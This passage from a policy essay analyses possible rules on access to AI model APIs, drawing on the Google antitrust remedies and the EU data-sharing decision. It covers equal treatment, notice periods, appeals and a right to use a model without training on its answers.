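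The case has moved slowly. The government sued in 2020 and won in 2024, and Google appealed in January 2026. On 7 May, Mehta refused to suspend the data-sharing and syndication orders during the appeal, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). He thought the request was premature, and Google can ask again later. MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order* (2026) quotes him as saying that the licence terms, safeguards and choice of competitors were "far from established".

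The government has also appealed, and in July it asked the D.C. Circuit to reverse Mehta's decision to let Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). In Mehta's court, Google argued that the government's proposals went beyond his order (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

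Google's conduct in Europe shows how a company can comply with a duty to supply without giving its rivals much. It began selling a dataset in March 2024, but released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the data was also about four and a half months old on average. The Commission found that Google's method removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries and that hardly anyone wanted the data. An AI developer could do something similar by offering rivals an old model on slow servers.

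The Commission gave more than 300 pages of reasons for the new terms, and it rejected Google's attempt to charge what the data was worth and to limit access to three years. Google has appealed, saying the data would not be anonymous enough (Schwartz (2026), in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*). A price based on Google's costs also isn't much use unless someone can verify those costs. DuckDuckGo, a competing search engine, asks who will check the costs Google reports, since rivals have to pass outside audits and Google doesn't (Rijo (2026), in *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*).

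### Equal treatment

A lighter rule would let developers set their own prices but stop them from singling out competitors. Brookings has proposed such a rule, a ban on unreasonable discrimination between similar customers, which it took from a report by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator. If a developer sold its model to nine coding companies but refused a tenth because that company was winning customers from the developer's own tool, the developer would probably break the rule. The regulator could order it to serve the tenth company at the price the others pay.

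This would deal with selective cutoffs, worse terms and late access to new models. It would also cost less to run than a full duty to supply, because the developer's published prices give the regulator a starting point. The main difficulty would be deciding which customers are alike. Cursor was much like any other coding tool until SpaceX acquired it, when it became part of a company whose AI division had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI would argue that this justified different treatment, and it might well win.

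Developers might also offer fewer custom deals if every discount could lead to a complaint. A start-up that now gets a discount for testing new features might lose it.

If the rule compares only outside customers with each other, a developer could still favour its own products. It could give its own coding tool a new model three months before any other company gets it. It could also raise the API price for all customers equally. In the earlier example, a rival as efficient as the developer can't make a profit once that price exceeds $8. Brookings is worried about developers favouring themselves, so the rule should cover the developer's own products too. The regulator would then have to examine the developer's internal costs, which would make the rule more burdensome.

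### Notice, reasons and appeals

A minimum notice period would help a company that can replace its supplier but needs time to switch. Suppose a coding company takes six weeks to adapt its product to another model. With five days' notice, as Windsurf got, it could have more than five weeks of poor service, whereas 60 days would let it switch before losing the old model. Anthropic's standard terms already promise 30 days' notice in ordinary cases, so a law would mainly need to restrict Anthropic's right to suspend suspected competitors sooner.

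Notice is risky when the developer suspects distillation. A customer that sent 200,000 requests a day could collect 12 million answers in 60 days, nearly as many as Anthropic says MiniMax took. The law could allow immediate suspension for fraud or a security threat, and let the developer limit other suspected distillers to their normal usage. It could also let the developer withhold new models during the notice period, as OpenAI did with Cursor, though that would make the notice less useful. The developer could still end supply when the period ended.

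A duty to give reasons would make it harder for developers to hide a commercial motive. A 2019 EU regulation required online marketplaces and app stores to give business sellers 30 days' notice and a statement of reasons before dropping them, with some exceptions. The regulation doesn't fit model APIs well, because the developer sells its own service rather than connecting businesses with consumers.

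Reasons are more useful if someone independent can review them. The Google judgment provides for this in its rules on advertisements. Google must tell the committee and the government before it acts against a competitor it thinks has broken its agreement. If the government objects and goes to court, Google has to wait at least two weeks, or longer if the judge gets involved. For search results, Google has to tell only the committee, and can do so at the same time as it acts.

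An appeal of this kind could catch errors, such as when an automated system mistakes a busy customer for a distiller. The developer would have to assign staff to the appeal and serve a customer it distrusts for a few more weeks. Explaining exactly how the developer spotted suspicious requests could help distillers avoid detection, so the reviewer might have to see some evidence in private. The right to appeal could apply only to businesses that have proved their identity and spent a certain amount, so that the developer doesn't have to give a hearing to every fraudulent account a distiller opens.

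The law would also have to specify which reasons justify refusing access. If developers could lawfully refuse a company for being a competitor, an appeal could only confirm that this was the real reason.

### Use without training

The rule that best fits the risk of distillation would give product companies a right to use a model but not to train on its answers. The EU decision on search data already separates use from training. Competitors can use Google's data to improve search, but they can't use it to train general-purpose AI models or to copy Google's results systematically. They have to keep Google's data separate from their own and pass an audit before they receive any.

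Under a similar rule, a coding company could send its users' requests to Claude and sell the answers as part of its product, even if the product competed with Claude Code. Anthropic could still forbid the company, or a rival laboratory, to train a model on those answers. The rule would remove the part of Anthropic's clause that is hardest to justify and keep the part that protects its investment in the model.

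The cost would depend on the customer. A start-up that trains no models could promise not to train any and accept an occasional check. A company like Cursor, whose owner trains frontier models, would have to keep the answers it gets from the developer's models away from the people who train the owner's, and let an auditor inspect its records. Those measures are expensive, and an audit might miss a copied file. For ordinary customers the remaining risk seems tolerable, because they would lose their access and face a lawsuit if the developer caught them distilling its models. If a customer's owner has already distilled the developer's models, the regulator might let the developer refuse access until the owner passes an audit.

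The regulator would still have to define training. A narrow definition would cover only training data, so a rival lab's engineers could use Claude to debug their training software. A broad definition would forbid that too and restore much of Anthropic's current clause.
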